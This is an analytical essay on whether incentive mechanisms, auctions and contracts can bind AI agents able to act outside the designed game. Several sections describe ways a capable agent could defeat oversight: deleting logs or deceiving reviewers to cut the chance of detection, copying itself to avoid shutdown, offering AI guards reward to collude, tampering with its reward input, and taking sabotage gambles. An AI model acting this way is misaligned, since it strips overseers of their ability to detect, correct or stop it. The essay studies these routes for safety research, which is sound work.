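# Whether incentive mechanisms can bind AI agents that can act outside the designed game

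## What an incentive mechanism promises, and on what assumptions

Mechanism design is the part of economic theory that works backwards from a desired result to the rules that would produce it. For example, a mechanism designer starts with who ought to win an auction and looks for rules that lead to that outcome, whereas most economists who study auctions take the rules as given and predict who will win. In his Nobel prize lecture, *Mechanism Design*, Maskin (2007) called this the "engineering" side of economics. The field developed around problems involving governments, sellers and voters, where the participants have information that the designer lacks and no particular wish to share it.

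AI safety researchers have since applied these tools, along with related ones from cryptography, to AI agents, which run code, manage inboxes and place trades on someone's behalf. They hope to make an agent behave safely even if nobody can check its goals. But the theorems hold for a fixed game, and a capable enough agent may have moves that the game leaves out, such as persuading the person in charge, breaking the software or getting the rules rewritten. Whether incentive mechanisms can bind such an agent depends a good deal on what the theorems assume.

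### The parts of a mechanism

Hurwicz (2007), in *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, defines a mechanism as a strategy domain for each participant, which is the set of moves open to them, and an outcome function, which assigns a physical result to every combination of moves. In an election, the moves are ballots and the outcome is the person who takes office. Game theorists call this pair a game form.

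A mechanism specifies the moves participants can make and the outcomes that follow, but not what participants want. It becomes a game when we add payoffs, which are numbers for how much each participant likes each outcome. Hurwicz distinguishes mechanisms from games because legislators can change moves and outcomes directly but have to take preferences as given.

Economists predict what people will do in a game by looking for an equilibrium. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per participant, in which nobody can gain by changing only their own. A dominant strategy meets a stronger condition, since it is best for a participant whatever the others do. A mechanism is incentive-compatible when each participant does best by acting as the designer intends.

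Maskin gives a small example of what a designer can get out of this. An energy authority has to pick one fuel for two consumers, Alice and Bob. In state 1 of the world oil is the reasonable compromise between them, and in state 2 it is gas. Alice and Bob know the state and the authority does not. Suppose the authority just asks them, and flips a coin if they disagree. Alice prefers gas to oil in both states, so she always answers "state 2". Bob prefers oil to gas in both states, so he always answers "state 1", and the authority ends up flipping a coin every time. Maskin has them play this game instead:

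| | Bob plays Left | Bob plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Alice plays Top | oil | coal |
| Alice plays Bottom | nuclear | gas |

In state 1, Bob prefers oil to coal and nuclear power to gas, so Left is his dominant strategy. Alice prefers oil to nuclear power, so she plays Top and the result is oil. In state 2, Alice prefers nuclear power to oil and gas to coal, so she plays Bottom whatever Bob does. Bob now prefers gas to nuclear power, so he plays Right and the result is gas. The authority gets the right fuel in both states, even though Alice and Bob care only about their own rankings.

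### A second-price auction, worked through

The second-price auction is the standard example of a dominant strategy. *Auctions* (Endriss, 2025) traces its analysis to a 1961 paper by the economist William Vickrey. Each bidder submits one sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. The winner's payoff is the item's value to that bidder minus the price. The losers pay nothing and have a payoff of zero.

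Carla and Dev are bidding for a painting that she values at 100 and he values at 80. The higher bidder wins and pays the other's bid. If both bid their true values, Carla wins, pays 80 and gains 20. She can't do better with a different bid, because her bid decides whether she wins but not the price she pays. Any bid above 80 gets her the same gain of 20, and any bid below 80 gets her nothing. Dev would have to bid above 100 to win, and he would then lose 20 by paying 100 for a painting he values at 80.

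That settles the matter only for these two bids. For the general case, write v for a bidder's value and p for the highest rival bid:

- If p is below v, winning is worth v − p, which is positive, and a bid of v wins.
- If p is above v, winning would cost the bidder p − v, and a bid of v loses.
- If p equals v, winning and losing are both worth zero.

So a bid of v always gets the better of the two available results, and the bidder never has to guess p. LibreTexts' *Vickrey Auction* explains the same point by showing what goes wrong with other bids. A bid below v changes the result only when the rival bid falls between that bid and v, and the bidder then loses an item worth having at that price. A bid above v changes the result only by making the bidder win at a price above v.

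The theorem is that u(v, p) ≥ u(b, p) for every bid b and every rival bid p, where u is the payoff and b can be any non-negative number. The proof compares a truthful bid only with other bids, so it doesn't show that Carla does better by bidding truthfully than by bribing the auctioneer.

The proof also depends on what the bidders value. Dev could bid 99, still lose, and reduce Carla's gain from 20 to 1. This costs him nothing, so the theorem does not rule it out, and if he enjoyed hurting Carla he would have a positive reason to do it. Incentive compatibility therefore requires some knowledge of what people value, even though the auctioneer never had to know the 100 or the 80.

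### Guarantees from cryptography

A cryptographic guarantee does not depend on what an attacker wants. Dodis and Rabin, in *Cryptography and Game Theory*, illustrate this with multiparty computation, in which several parties compute a joint result, such as the winner of a sealed auction, without showing one another their inputs. A protocol for this is secure if an adversary who controls some of the parties can learn and distort no more than if an incorruptible third party had collected the inputs and announced the answer. The proof has to hold even for an adversary that behaves irrationally and harms itself. However, it covers only adversaries that fit a stated model of what an attacker can see, do and compute, and changing the model changes the theorem. Dodis and Rabin report that against an attacker with unlimited computing power, private channels between the parties are enough to protect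 a computation in which fewer than a third of them are corrupt. If the parties also have a broadcast channel and accept a tiny chance of error, the limit rises to just under half. An incentive mechanism therefore depends on correct assumptions about both payoffs and available moves, while a cryptographic protocol needs no assumptions about payoffs but still depends on an accurate description of the attacker's capabilities.

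### Why these tools appeal to people working on AI safety

Alignment is the effort to give AI systems the values that their developers intend. It remains unsolved, and nobody can yet reliably determine a system's values from its internal workings. In *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) point out that an auctioneer can raise revenue without a satisfactory theory of how the human brain produces a choice. They propose a similar approach to AI systems, in which the designer does not know the agent's preferences or full abilities and looks for rewards that make honesty and obedience the agent's best choice. On one of their readings, "preferences" is shorthand for coherent behaviour, so the approach does not depend on whether an AI system really wants anything.

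A piece of their algebra shows the appeal. Suppose that a human wants an agent's action a to match some fact θ, which the agent can see. The agent has a bias b: it would most like to choose θ + b, and its payoff is −(a − θ − b)². Now add a reward of −2ba. The total is

−(a − θ − b)² − 2ba = −(a − θ)² − 2bθ − b².

The last two terms do not depend on a, so the agent does best by choosing a = θ, which is what the human wanted. The agent is still biased but has no reason to act on that bias. In this version the designer has to know b. Bergemann and colleagues then let a weaker AI monitor that can observe b choose the reward, and they construct a menu of rewards from which the monitor does best by picking the right one. The monitor may also be biased, provided the designer knows an upper limit on the size of that bias.

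*Teaming Up with AI* (2026) recommends modelling AI agents as rational players and calls this approach "future-proof", because the description will get more accurate as the agents improve. This seems half right. A better optimiser fits the theory of rational choice more closely, but it is also better at finding moves that the designer missed. *Computational Complexity Theory*, part of the research agenda of the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), gives a different reason for interest in incentive mechanisms. Many approaches to safety have humans or weaker AI systems supervising more capable ones, and AISI wants formal results about when that can work because it thinks experiments alone will not give high assurance.

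The proposals for AI fall into four main kinds:

- Payment and reward contracts make cooperation worth more to the agent than the alternatives, whether through the steady wages of Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) or through the compensation, mostly held in escrow, of Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* ("schemers" being AI systems that covertly work against their developers).
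- Under peer discipline, which Bergemann and colleagues also analyse, the designer scores each agent's report against the reports of other agents.
- In debate, which Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, describe and try to improve on, two AI systems with opposing claims argue before a weaker judge.
- In an interactive proof, a trusted verifier with little computing power questions a powerful prover that it does not trust, and Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, use neural networks for both roles.

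### What follows when the agent can do more

The modelled action space, M, is the set of moves in the designer's analysis, and F is the set of everything the agent can actually do. An out-of-model action is anything in F that is not in M. Hurwicz called the game played over all of F the "true game". The designer has proved that some intended move m\* is the agent's best choice in M. What does that imply when F is larger than M?

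The proof implies only that any gain from departing from m\* must come from an action outside M, because it already covers every action inside. Whether the agent departs then depends on whether its best action outside M has a higher payoff than m\*. Carla's honest bid is worth 20 to her, so she stays honest as long as no scheme outside the bidding nets her more than 20. Whether such a scheme exists depends on the auctioneer, the building and the law, so it can't be determined from the bidding proof. The theorem for a cryptographic protocol doesn't provide even this comparison, because it doesn't cover attacks outside the adversary model.

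AISI's *Economic Theory and Game Theory* lists as an open research problem how well proposed safety mechanisms hold up against unknown actions in an AI's action space. Recent work by Bergemann and colleagues addresses part of this problem. In their framework, the designer does not know which actions a particular agent can carry out, and a capable agent may pretend to be a weak one. But every action still comes from a "known finite universe", and they leave for future work the question of robustness to what agents can do. Their menu of rewards for the monitored agent assigns minus infinity to every action off the permitted list. That would deter any such action as long as the reward is delivered, but the menu does not cover actions that prevent the scoring itself.

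Some gaps in the model are easy to close, though moves that nobody has thought of are harder to deal with. Dodis and Rabin note that game theorists normally assume that the game goes on, so the model doesn't cover a player who walks away unless the designer adds "abort" as a move and gives it a payoff. Adding a move is routine once somebody has identified it. Collusion is also a known problem. Carla could pay Dev 10 to bid zero, win the painting for nothing and come out 90 ahead. The proof doesn't rule this out because it considers only one bidder deviating at a time, but theorists have stricter kinds of equilibrium that also rule out profitable deviations by groups.

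### Three ways out

Economists sometimes describe Nash equilibria as self-enforcing, since no player gains by leaving one. Hurwicz rejects this because the argument assumes that players consider only legal moves and that some machinery will deliver the outcomes the rules specify. He also observes that people can change the game form. For AI agents, it helps to sort actions outside the designed game by whether they act on the operators, the implementation or the rules.

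Operators are the people who run, judge or maintain the mechanism. Carla might bribe the auctioneer. Paying him to reveal Dev's bid would waste money, because a truthful bid is already her best reply to any rival bid. Paying him to lose Dev's envelope is worth up to 80 to her, because with no second bid (and no minimum price) she gets the painting for free. Similarly, an AI agent might persuade, deceive or wear down the human who grades its work. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that the classical theory of interactive proofs assumes the verifier is an algorithm that carries out every check exactly, whereas the paper's human reviewer can make mistakes. An agent that exploits those mistakes may not appear to break any rule, because it submits an answer, as the rules allow. The outcome function leaves out the answer's effect on the reader.

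The implementation is the software and hardware that carry out the rules. If the auction runs through a web form, Carla might enter a string of characters that makes the program discard every other bid. This attack is possible because the program accepts text where the mathematical model has only numbers. Information can also leak through a side channel, which is a physical or software effect that the model omits, such as the time a machine takes to reply.

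An agent can also get the mechanism itself replaced, without tampering with the people or software that run it. Dev cannot gain by bidding against Carla, but he might persuade the seller to admit only local buyers. That would exclude Carla and let him get a painting worth 80 to him for nothing. Redwood Research discusses a version of this for AI, in which a misaligned system tries to steer the training of its successor so that the successor shares its aims. They think an early system would find this hard, partly because it would have to work covertly on a problem that its own developers had failed to solve.

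A plan can combine these routes. An agent might trick an engineer into handing over a password and then use it to edit the scoring code. The distinction still matters because the routes need different defences. Flawless code does not stop a judge from believing a false story, and an honest judge will apply Dev's new rule as faithfully as the old one.

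## The objection that a capable agent plays a larger game than the designed one

An agent that can reach the operators, the software or the rules may still stay inside the designed game, because it can lose more by leaving than it gains. Hurwicz calls the moves that a mechanism prescribes "legal" strategies, and everything else a participant could feasibly do "illegal" strategies. To compare staying with leaving, a designer needs to know the consequences of both kinds. The true game contains both, and its true outcome function gives the real consequences of cheating.

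Hurwicz is concerned with people who might risk an illegal strategy, not those who would never consider one. For him, enforcement succeeds when the outcomes of the true game make illegal strategies less attractive than legal ones. A strong version would require that, for every player, some legal strategy does better than each illegal one whatever the other players do. He considers this too strict and settles for a somewhat weaker standard, because a normally law-abiding player may not gain by staying honest when everyone else cheats.

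A Nash equilibrium can fail even this weaker standard, which is why Hurwicz denies that equilibria enforce themselves. He also denies that they implement themselves. His example is Social Security, where somebody has to check who is entitled to a payment, collect the money and send it out. A contract that pays an AI agent for honest work needs similar administration, and the agent might interfere with it.

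### The auction with an illegal move

Carla, who values the painting at 100, gains 20 by bidding honestly against Dev's 80. Suppose a clerk will alter the record for a bribe of 15, so that Carla wins and pays nothing for the painting. She then gains 100 − 15 = 85, 65 more than by bidding honestly.

The auctioneer can respond with an inspector who catches the alteration with probability q. If that happens, Carla loses the painting, pays a fine and doesn't get her 15 back. Her expected payoff from cheating is

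(1 − q) × 100 − 15 − q × fine = 85 − q(100 + fine).

Honesty is still worth 20, so cheating doesn't pay as long as q(100 + fine) is at least 65. If the inspector catches one alteration in four, a fine of 160 leaves Carla indifferent, and any larger fine makes honesty strictly better. The auctioneer has then enforced the rules in Hurwicz's sense without making Carla a more honest person.

This calculation assumes that Carla can't change q or the fine. Suppose that for another 20 she can get the inspector's assistant to lose most of the files, which cuts q from 0.25 to 0.05. With the fine at 160, cheating now brings her 85 − 20 − 0.05 × 260 = 52. The auctioneer could offset this by raising the fine to 800. But if the same 20 gets q down to 0.01, the fine has to be 4,400, and if it gets q down to zero, no fine is large enough to deter her. Carla would pay up to 65 to get q down to zero.

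Carla could also leave the inspector alone and move her money abroad to avoid the fine. If the auctioneer can then collect only 20 of the 160, cheating brings her 85 − 0.25 × 120 = 55. Announcing a bigger fine makes no difference, because the auctioneer can't collect the extra money either.

For an AI agent, q is the chance that its developers notice misconduct, and the fine is whatever they can still do about it, such as withholding a payment, retraining the agent or shutting it down. The objection is that a sufficiently capable agent can affect both. It might lower q by deleting the logs or convincing the people who read them that nothing is wrong, and it might avoid retraining or shutdown by copying itself somewhere the developers can't reach. A penalty that deters a weak agent may fail to deter a strong one, even if both have the same preferences and face the same rules.

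### Who watches the inspector

Having somebody watch the inspector raises the question of whether that person can be trusted, and each further level of guards raises it again. Hurwicz took his title from the Roman satirist Juvenal, who thought it useless to set guards over wives because nobody could trust the guards. Hurwicz remarks that "an infinity of guardians is not usually available". Giving each guard several people to watch helps only until the guards have more people than they can watch.

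But Hurwicz thinks Juvenal was too pessimistic, since anyone can observe that many rules hold up reasonably well in practice. He offers several reasons:

- Some enforcement is purely physical. A device at an unauthorised car park exit can slash a driver's tyres with no guard present, and some tribes in what is now Washington state punished offenders by leaving them on an island too far out to swim from.
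- Some people in power are honest and discourage corruption below them. Hurwicz calls them "intervenors" and thinks they are rare but real.
- Voters can act as the top level of guardians by throwing out officials who tolerate corruption, and this gives the next official a selfish reason to behave.
- Guards can watch one another in a circle. Guard 2 watches guard 1, guard 3 watches guard 2 and guard 1 watches guard 3, which makes the chain finite.

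He also describes an agency whose members took bribes and passed a share to their supervisors, who passed a share to theirs. Higher judicial officials broke this up with a sting operation that advanced their own careers. So self-interest can stop the regress without anyone acting selflessly. He mentions Prohibition as a contrasting case, where the authorities never managed to enforce the law.

These examples are good evidence that enforcement among humans is often possible, but weaker evidence about an agent much more capable than its guards. The island works because the person on it can't build a boat. An honest intervenor resists bribes but can still believe a false report. Voters can remove a corrupt official only if they find out about the corruption and the official can't stop the election. Hurwicz attaches a similar condition to the circle of guards, which works if watching the guards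 makes them behave.

So his replies refute the claim that enforcement is impossible in principle. They leave open how far an AI agent's abilities can exceed those of its guards before the devices, honest officials and elections stop working.

### Bostrom's reward tokens

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered incentives for AI systems far more capable than humans. According to the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies' account of the book, he treats controlling such a system as what economists call a principal-agent problem, which arises when somebody (the principal) hires somebody else (the agent) who has different interests and better information. He divides the possible solutions into limiting what the AI can do and choosing what it wants. "Incentive methods" belong to the first group, and they arrange the AI's surroundings so that acting against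 its principals isn't in its interest.

His most developed example uses cryptographic reward tokens, which are strings of numbers that serve as keys to ciphers. They mean very little to humans, but the developers build the AI so that receiving them is its final goal. The developers create the tokens before they create the AI, store them securely and destroy them if the AI tries to take them.

The AI's total utility has an upper limit. The first token is worth 99% of that total, the second is worth 99% of what remains, and so on. Bostrom then requires that the AI always believe that defecting carries at least a 2% risk of losing the next token and that cooperating keeps that risk below 1%.

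If everything the AI can still gain is worth 1, the next token is worth 0.99 and all the later ones together are worth 0.01. Even if defecting secured every later token for certain, the AI would have at most a 98% chance of the next one, so it would expect at most 0.98 × 0.99 + 0.01 = 0.9802. If it cooperates throughout and gets each token with a probability above 99%, it expects more than 0.99. Seizing power to collect tokens forever is therefore worth less to the AI than cooperating, because nearly everything it cares about is in the next token.

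This removes one of the usual reasons for an AI to seek power, since distant rewards hardly count. But the 2% and the 1% describe the world outside the tokens, and they stay true only if somebody maintains the conditions behind them. Suppose the AI thinks its human administrators are careless and estimates a 5% risk of losing the next token even if it cooperates. If taking over the storage room would cut that risk to 3%, defecting is the better choice, and the steep discounting makes it more urgent.

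Bostrom raises this problem himself. The AI may worry that the humans in charge will make mistakes, become incapacitated or lose power to a new regime, and it may take precautions that endanger people. He also doubts that humans could tell whether the AI's results were actually good for them. If they couldn't, they wouldn't know when to withhold a token. Finally, he raises what he calls "esoteric considerations", such as the AI's uncertainty about whether it lives in a simulation.

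The scheme also works only on an AI that wants tokens and has exactly this steep, bounded utility function. Building such an AI means giving a system particular values and knowing that it has them, and incentive mechanisms were attractive because they seemed to avoid that task. IEET's reviewer touches on this difficulty when he complains that incentive methods overlap with choosing the AI's motives.

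Bostrom's discussion of confinement also shows how easily a designer can overlook a move. An AI sealed in a room with no robot arms and no network cable could still affect other devices by shuffling electrons in its own processors to generate radio waves. Metal shielding would prevent this, but the designer would have to anticipate the problem first.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, argues that designers cannot foresee the strategies of an agent more capable than they are. A chess amateur can be confident that a grandmaster will win without knowing how. An amateur who could predict the grandmaster's every move would play as well as the grandmaster. If this is right, any list of forbidden moves will omit some that should be on it.

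We can still say some things about what a stronger player will do, because a designer can sometimes limit all strategies at once. The grandmaster still can't move a rook diagonally, and the second-price theorem covers every possible bid without anyone having to list them. For an AI agent, it matters whether the limits are as firm as the rules of chess or have gaps, like a locked room that somebody forgot to shield.

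### Agents that interfere with their own reward

Bostrom's AI pursues tokens because its makers chose that goal. A related argument starts from reinforcement learning, a common training method in which an agent learns to choose actions that bring more numerical reward. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Everitt, Hutter and colleagues asked whether sufficiently capable agents of this kind will always find ways to shortcut their reward signals, and studied when tampering helps an agent achieve its goals. Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne argued in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022) that tampering should be expected under certain assumptions.

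Cohen explains the argument in the Hear This Idea interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. He begins by supposing that the designers have a magic box that displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera reads the number and sends it to the agent as its reward, so the designers don't have to worry about rewarding the wrong thing.

However, the agent can explain its past rewards in two ways. Reward could be the number on the box (the "distal" model) or the number the camera records (the "proximal" model). Both models fit the data equally well as long as nothing has come between the box and the camera. An agent that maximises the number on the box improves the world, whereas an agent that maximises the number the camera records could get the same reward by putting a sheet of paper with a 1 written on it in front of the camera.

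The argument that an advanced agent ends up with the second aim, and that this is dangerous, uses six assumptions:

1. The agent forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from at least as well as a human would. Cohen imagines an agent that gets fifty tries at each of a series of unfamiliar video games. To do well it has to work out quickly what earns reward in each one.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, so it will pay for information that is worth having. Cohen has designed an agent that breaks this assumption, but he thinks that normal progress in the field would lead to agents that satisfy it.
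3. It doesn't start out thinking that the distal model is vastly more likely. A chess program probably would, because "I get reward for winning" is much simpler than a theory involving planet Earth and a computer that simulates a chess game. An agent that already needs a detailed picture of cameras and computers for its work can represent the proximal model at little extra cost.
4. Experiments are cheap. The agent can hold a piece of paper in front of the camera and see which number becomes its reward. This assumption fails for a "myopic" agent that cares only about the next few rewards, since the test would use up much of the time it cares about.
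5. The agent has enough possible actions that some course of action would give it secure control of its reward, which in Cohen's account probably means taking over the world.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent will probably beat a less capable opponent in any contest that it is possible to win.

Under the first four assumptions, the agent runs a test and learns that reward depends on what the camera records. It then has a reason to protect the camera from anything that might interfere, including the people who would switch it off. The reward gives it no reason to stop. If building a defence against comets would raise the probability of maximal reward over the next million years from 0.999999 to 0.9999999, the agent will build one. Humans want some of the same energy to grow food, and the last two assumptions imply that they would lose this contest. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could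 present a serious danger to humans* gives the same conclusion in its summary of the paper.

The designers could try to teach the agent that paper doesn't count by covering the camera from time to time and pressing a button that means "ignore this reward". But the agent could then learn that reward is whatever the camera sees when nobody is pressing the button, which again fits all the data. Cohen thinks that enough such tricks might make the proximal model too complicated for an agent to ever consider, and he would like people to test this.

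Cohen also doubts that the argument applies to moderately capable agents. If an agent visibly tampers with its reward and can't take over, people will shut it down, so tampering is a poor way to get reward in the long run. In terms of the auction, q is high and the developers can still collect the fine. The agent has reason to tamper openly only once it can stop people from acting on what they detect.

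Using other AI systems as guards doesn't reassure Cohen. If the guards also want reward and would seize it if they could, a more advanced agent can offer them maximal reward forever in exchange for staying quiet. One such offer could win over all three guards in Hurwicz's circle at once. The interviewers suggest that two equally capable agents might hold each other in check, but Cohen thinks they would do better by securing both of their rewards and leaving humans out. His argument depends on the guards planning far ahead and having good reason to believe the offer. A myopic guard, for instance, would place little value on reward in the distant future.

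### Whether trained agents want reward at all

Critics of this argument deny that training by reward produces an agent that wants reward. Hear This Idea's interviewer cites Alex Turner's post *Reward is not the optimization target* and explains the idea with dogs. Suppose a breeder takes ten puppies, breeds from the one best at a task, and repeats this for many generations. The resulting dogs may be excellent at the task without knowing that anyone was selecting them. On this view, reward shapes an agent from outside during training, and the finished agent may pursue something else.

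Cohen replies that the word "want" is a distraction. To succeed at an unfamiliar video game, an agent has to treat some observation, such as the score on the screen, as evidence about what it should do. Because the agent can interfere with this observation, the problem is the same whatever its deeper motives. He also finds it hard to believe that an agent could collect far more reward than any human without trying to.

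The critics reply that a monk can work out that narcotics would feel wonderful and still refuse them, because they would pull him away from what he cares about now. A keen player may likewise use the score to learn a game and have no interest in a high score obtained by cheating. Such a player is maximising something like "the score I would have had without cheating", which tampering with the display does not raise.

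The critics seem right that Cohen's first assumption doesn't settle the matter. An agent can form excellent hypotheses about the source of its reward yet care about something else. But the critics have shown only that a well-behaved agent is possible, and a developer would need a way to know that training had produced one.

Their reply also offers mechanism designers limited reassurance. An agent that cares about something other than reward may still want control of its training process, because further training could change its goals. An incentive mechanism also has to offer the agent something it wants. Offering more reward gives an agent no reason to cooperate if it doesn't care about reward, and an agent that does care has a motive to get the reward by other means. An agent like the keen player, who wants the score only when it is earned, would avoid both problems, but the mechanism would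 then depend on the agent having that scruple.

### Profits outside the system

An agent can also have a reason to spoil a mechanism while making only legal moves. Suppose that Dev, who doesn't know Carla's bid, bids 130. He wins and pays 100 for a painting worth 80 to him, losing 20. But he owns ten other works by the same painter, and the higher sale price adds 5 to the value of each, so a bid that looks irrational to the auctioneer leaves him 30 ahead. The auctioneer correctly listed the moves Dev could make but left the gain on his other paintings out of his payoffs.

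*Rationality is Self-Defeating in Permissionless Systems* (Ford and Böhme, 2019) bases a general argument on this kind of outside profit. It concerns cryptocurrencies that anyone can join anonymously. Analysts of these systems can assume that attackers are "Byzantine", meaning they may do anything, or "rational", meaning they break the rules only for profit. Classic protocols that tolerate Byzantine attackers need more than two thirds of the participants to be honest. If attackers are merely rational, a designer might hope to tolerate a majority of them, or even all of them, by making every attack unprofitable.

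Ford and Böhme make three assumptions about such a system:

- It is open to anonymous participants, so the police can't be expected to find an attacker.
- It doesn't control most of the world's wealth, so somebody outside can raise as much money as the whole system is worth.
- Its security really does depend on participants avoiding some unprofitable behaviour, which would break the system or at least make failure noticeably more likely.

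An attacker can then bet against the system somewhere else. One way is short selling, in which the attacker borrows some of the currency, sells it and buys it back later, at a profit if the price has dropped. For example, suppose an attack carries a penalty of 10 million inside the system and has an even chance of halving the price. An attacker who has sold 60 million short expects to gain 0.5 × 30 = 15 million from the bet, or 5 million after the penalty. If the designers double the penalty to 20 million, a short position of 100 million makes the attack profitable again, provided enough people will take the other side of the bet.

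Inside the system, the attacker appears to be wasting money, which the designers assumed nobody would do. Ford and Böhme conclude that the rationality assumption is useless in an open system. A system that can survive arbitrary behaviour doesn't need the assumption, and one that can't gives somebody a rational motive to violate it. They add that the danger grows as the system succeeds, because a larger system attracts deeper markets for betting against it.

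They call this a rough and informal sketch, and they concede that large systems rarely suffer the known profitable attacks, probably because of risk aversion and other costs. A later paper by Zhang, Bastankhah and colleagues goes further with a game-theoretic model of attacks on Bitcoin and Ethereum. In the model, an attacker shares the profits with participants who help, and they prove that every rational participant then has an incentive to follow the malicious protocol. They say that rationality assumptions give "a false sense of security". Their proof is also about a modelled game, so whether it applies to real systems depends on whether participants face the payoffs it describes.

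Ford and Böhme also say that their argument doesn't apply in the same way to a closed group whose members know one another's identities and can sue for damages, or to a national currency whose users the police can identify and arrest. An AI agent that works only on its developer's servers is closer to these cases, since the developer knows which system acted and can record what it did. An agent that trades on the open internet through throwaway accounts is much closer to an anonymous attacker. The exception also relies on courts and police being able to reach the offender, which is the assumption that failed when Carla moved her money abroad.

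### From "incentive-compatible" to "safe"

The objection is correct that proving a mechanism incentive-compatible doesn't prove it safe. Safety also requires that no feasible action outside the model gives the agent a higher payoff, and that the agent has no outside stake that changes its payoffs. The proof can't establish either premise, and both become harder to defend as an agent gets better at avoiding detection and punishment.

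None of these arguments shows that an agent can always profit by acting outside the designed game, so they don't show that mechanisms are useless. Carla needs an inspector she can corrupt cheaply, Cohen's agent needs long horizons and a realistic prospect of taking over, and Ford and Böhme's attacker needs an open system and somebody to bet against. A developer may be able to remove some of these conditions.

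The rules of the legal game also affect how much enforcement is needed. If Dev had bid 50 instead of 80, Carla would gain 50 by bidding honestly and only 35 more by bribing the clerk. If the inspector still caught one alteration in four, a fine of 40 would be enough to deter her, instead of 160. A designer can't count on low rival bids, but can choose rules that leave more to agents who follow them. Gabriel Carroll's work on robust contracts addresses the harder case where the designer doesn't know what else the agent could do.

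## Contracts built for actions the designer cannot list

To deter Carla from bribing the clerk, the auctioneer had to know that the clerk was corruptible and what he charged. Carroll (2015), in *Robustness and Linear Contracts*, asks what an employer can guarantee herself without that kind of knowledge. The employer knows some of the actions a worker can take, but not what others there may be or how likely they are. She judges each contract by the lowest expected income it could leave her with. Carroll proves that she can still guarantee herself a positive amount, and that paying the worker a fixed share of output gives the highest guarantee.

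He was trying to explain why real contracts so often use simple shares when textbook models tend to recommend more complicated schemes. His description of the worker fits an AI agent whose abilities nobody fully knows at least as well as it fits most employees, though he wasn't writing about AI.

### A guarantee from a fixed share

Suppose Mina hires an AI agent to run her online shop. In Carroll's model, only two features of an action matter: how much output it is likely to produce and what it costs the agent. Mina sees the output but not the action. She pays the agent a share α of the output and keeps the rest. She can never pay it less than zero, a restriction economists call limited liability. She knows the agent can do ordinary sales work, but it may also be able to do other things.

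Her guarantee follows in four steps:

1. Let V be what the agent would expect to earn from its best known action under this contract, after subtracting the cost. The agent really can take that action, so whatever it chooses instead must be worth at least V to it.
2. No action has a negative cost, so the agent's expected pay before costs is also at least V.
3. Mina keeps 1 − α of every unit of output and the agent gets α. Her income is therefore always (1 − α)/α times the agent's pay.
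4. So Mina can expect at least (1 − α)/α × V.

In Carroll's example, the worker gets a third of the output and could earn 400 from an action the employer knows about. He would choose a different action only if it earned him at least as much. The employer keeps twice what the worker gets, so she can expect at least 800.

The argument doesn't depend on what the unknown actions are. The extra options of a more capable agent can't reduce its earnings below V, and Mina's income is tied to the agent's pay. Carroll also shows that the guarantee is the same whether the agent has one unknown action or any number of them. This is a serious reply to the objection that a designer's proof becomes weaker as the agent finds new moves.

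Suppose ordinary sales work produces 100 on average and costs the agent 25. If Mina offers half, the agent can expect 50 − 25 = 25 from it, and her guarantee is 1 × 25 = 25. A share of 40% would leave the agent with 15 and guarantee her 1.5 × 15 = 22.5. A share of 60% would guarantee her about 23.3. In general, if the known action has expected output E and cost c, the guarantee is

((1 − α)/α) × (αE − c) = E + c − αE − c/α.

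The guarantee is largest when α = √(c/E), where it equals (√E − √c)². In Mina's case, α is a half and the guarantee is (10 − 5)² = 25.

If the agent does the sales work, Mina keeps 50. Her worst case is an unknown action that costs the agent nothing and brings in slightly more than 50. The agent then gets a little over 25, which it prefers to working, and Mina also gets about 25. If she were certain the agent could only do sales work, she could offer it a quarter of the output and keep 75. But a quarter share just covers the cost of the work, so the agent would drop it for any effortless alternative, however little that produced. Mina gives up 25 in the ordinary case to protect herself against such alternatives.

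A sales target would protect Mina less well. Suppose she pays a bonus of 50 if output reaches 80, and ordinary work reliably produces 100. The agent can again expect 25 from working. But if it can also use an effortless trick that produces 80 slightly more than half the time and nothing otherwise, it can expect a little over 25 from the trick. It would therefore choose the trick, leaving Mina with about 15 on average.

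To prove that no contract beats the best share, Carroll shows how to turn any rival into a share that guarantees at least as much. The worst average result that the rival allows can be marked as a point on a graph of pay against output. A straight line passes through that point and lies on or above the rival's whole pay curve. If Mina uses this line as her contract, she pays the agent at least as much at every level of output, so its known work becomes at least as attractive and her guarantee doesn't fall. If the line starts above zero, she can drop the fixed payment, which saves her money without changing the agent's preferred action.

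She can do better still by tossing a coin. Kambhampati (2022) proves in *Randomization is Optimal in the Robust Principal-Agent Problem* that choosing at random among share contracts beats the best single contract, provided that the best single contract pays the agent more than nothing. Suppose Mina tosses a coin to set the agent's share at 40% or 60% and tells the agent the result before it acts. An effortless action that brings in 38 would tempt an agent on 40%, but an agent on 60% would rather do the sales work. The action has to bring in over 58 to tempt the agent at both shares, and Mina then averages about 29. That is her worst case for this pair of shares, and it is better than 25.

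The gain depends on the agent having the same secret actions whichever way the coin lands. An agent that can write a new tool after reading its contract might have different secret actions for each share. Mina's guarantee would then drop to about 22.9, and she would have done better simply offering half.

### Sabotage, theft and false readings

Carroll sets the lowest possible output at zero, so the worst that Mina's agent can do is produce nothing. AISI points out that this excludes actions like corporate sabotage, which could severely harm the employer, and it doesn't want to rule them out for AI agents. In its research agenda, AISI asks which mechanism is best when making harm less likely also makes the AI system less useful.

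Limited liability makes damage hard to handle. Suppose the agent finds an effortless gamble that either brings in 110 or does 1,000 worth of damage, with equal chances. The agent gets 55 if the gamble succeeds and nothing if it fails, which averages 27.5 and beats the 25 from honest work. Mina gains 55 or loses 1,000, an average loss of 472.5. The agent has no wish to hurt her, but it takes the gamble because it bears none of the loss.

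Carroll notes that zero is only a convention. If the lowest possible output is some other known number, the best contract pays a share of the amount by which output exceeds it. In effect, Mina pays the agent for damage it doesn't do. This becomes expensive quickly. If the worst possible damage is D, his formula gives her a guarantee of

(√(100 + D) − 5)² − D.

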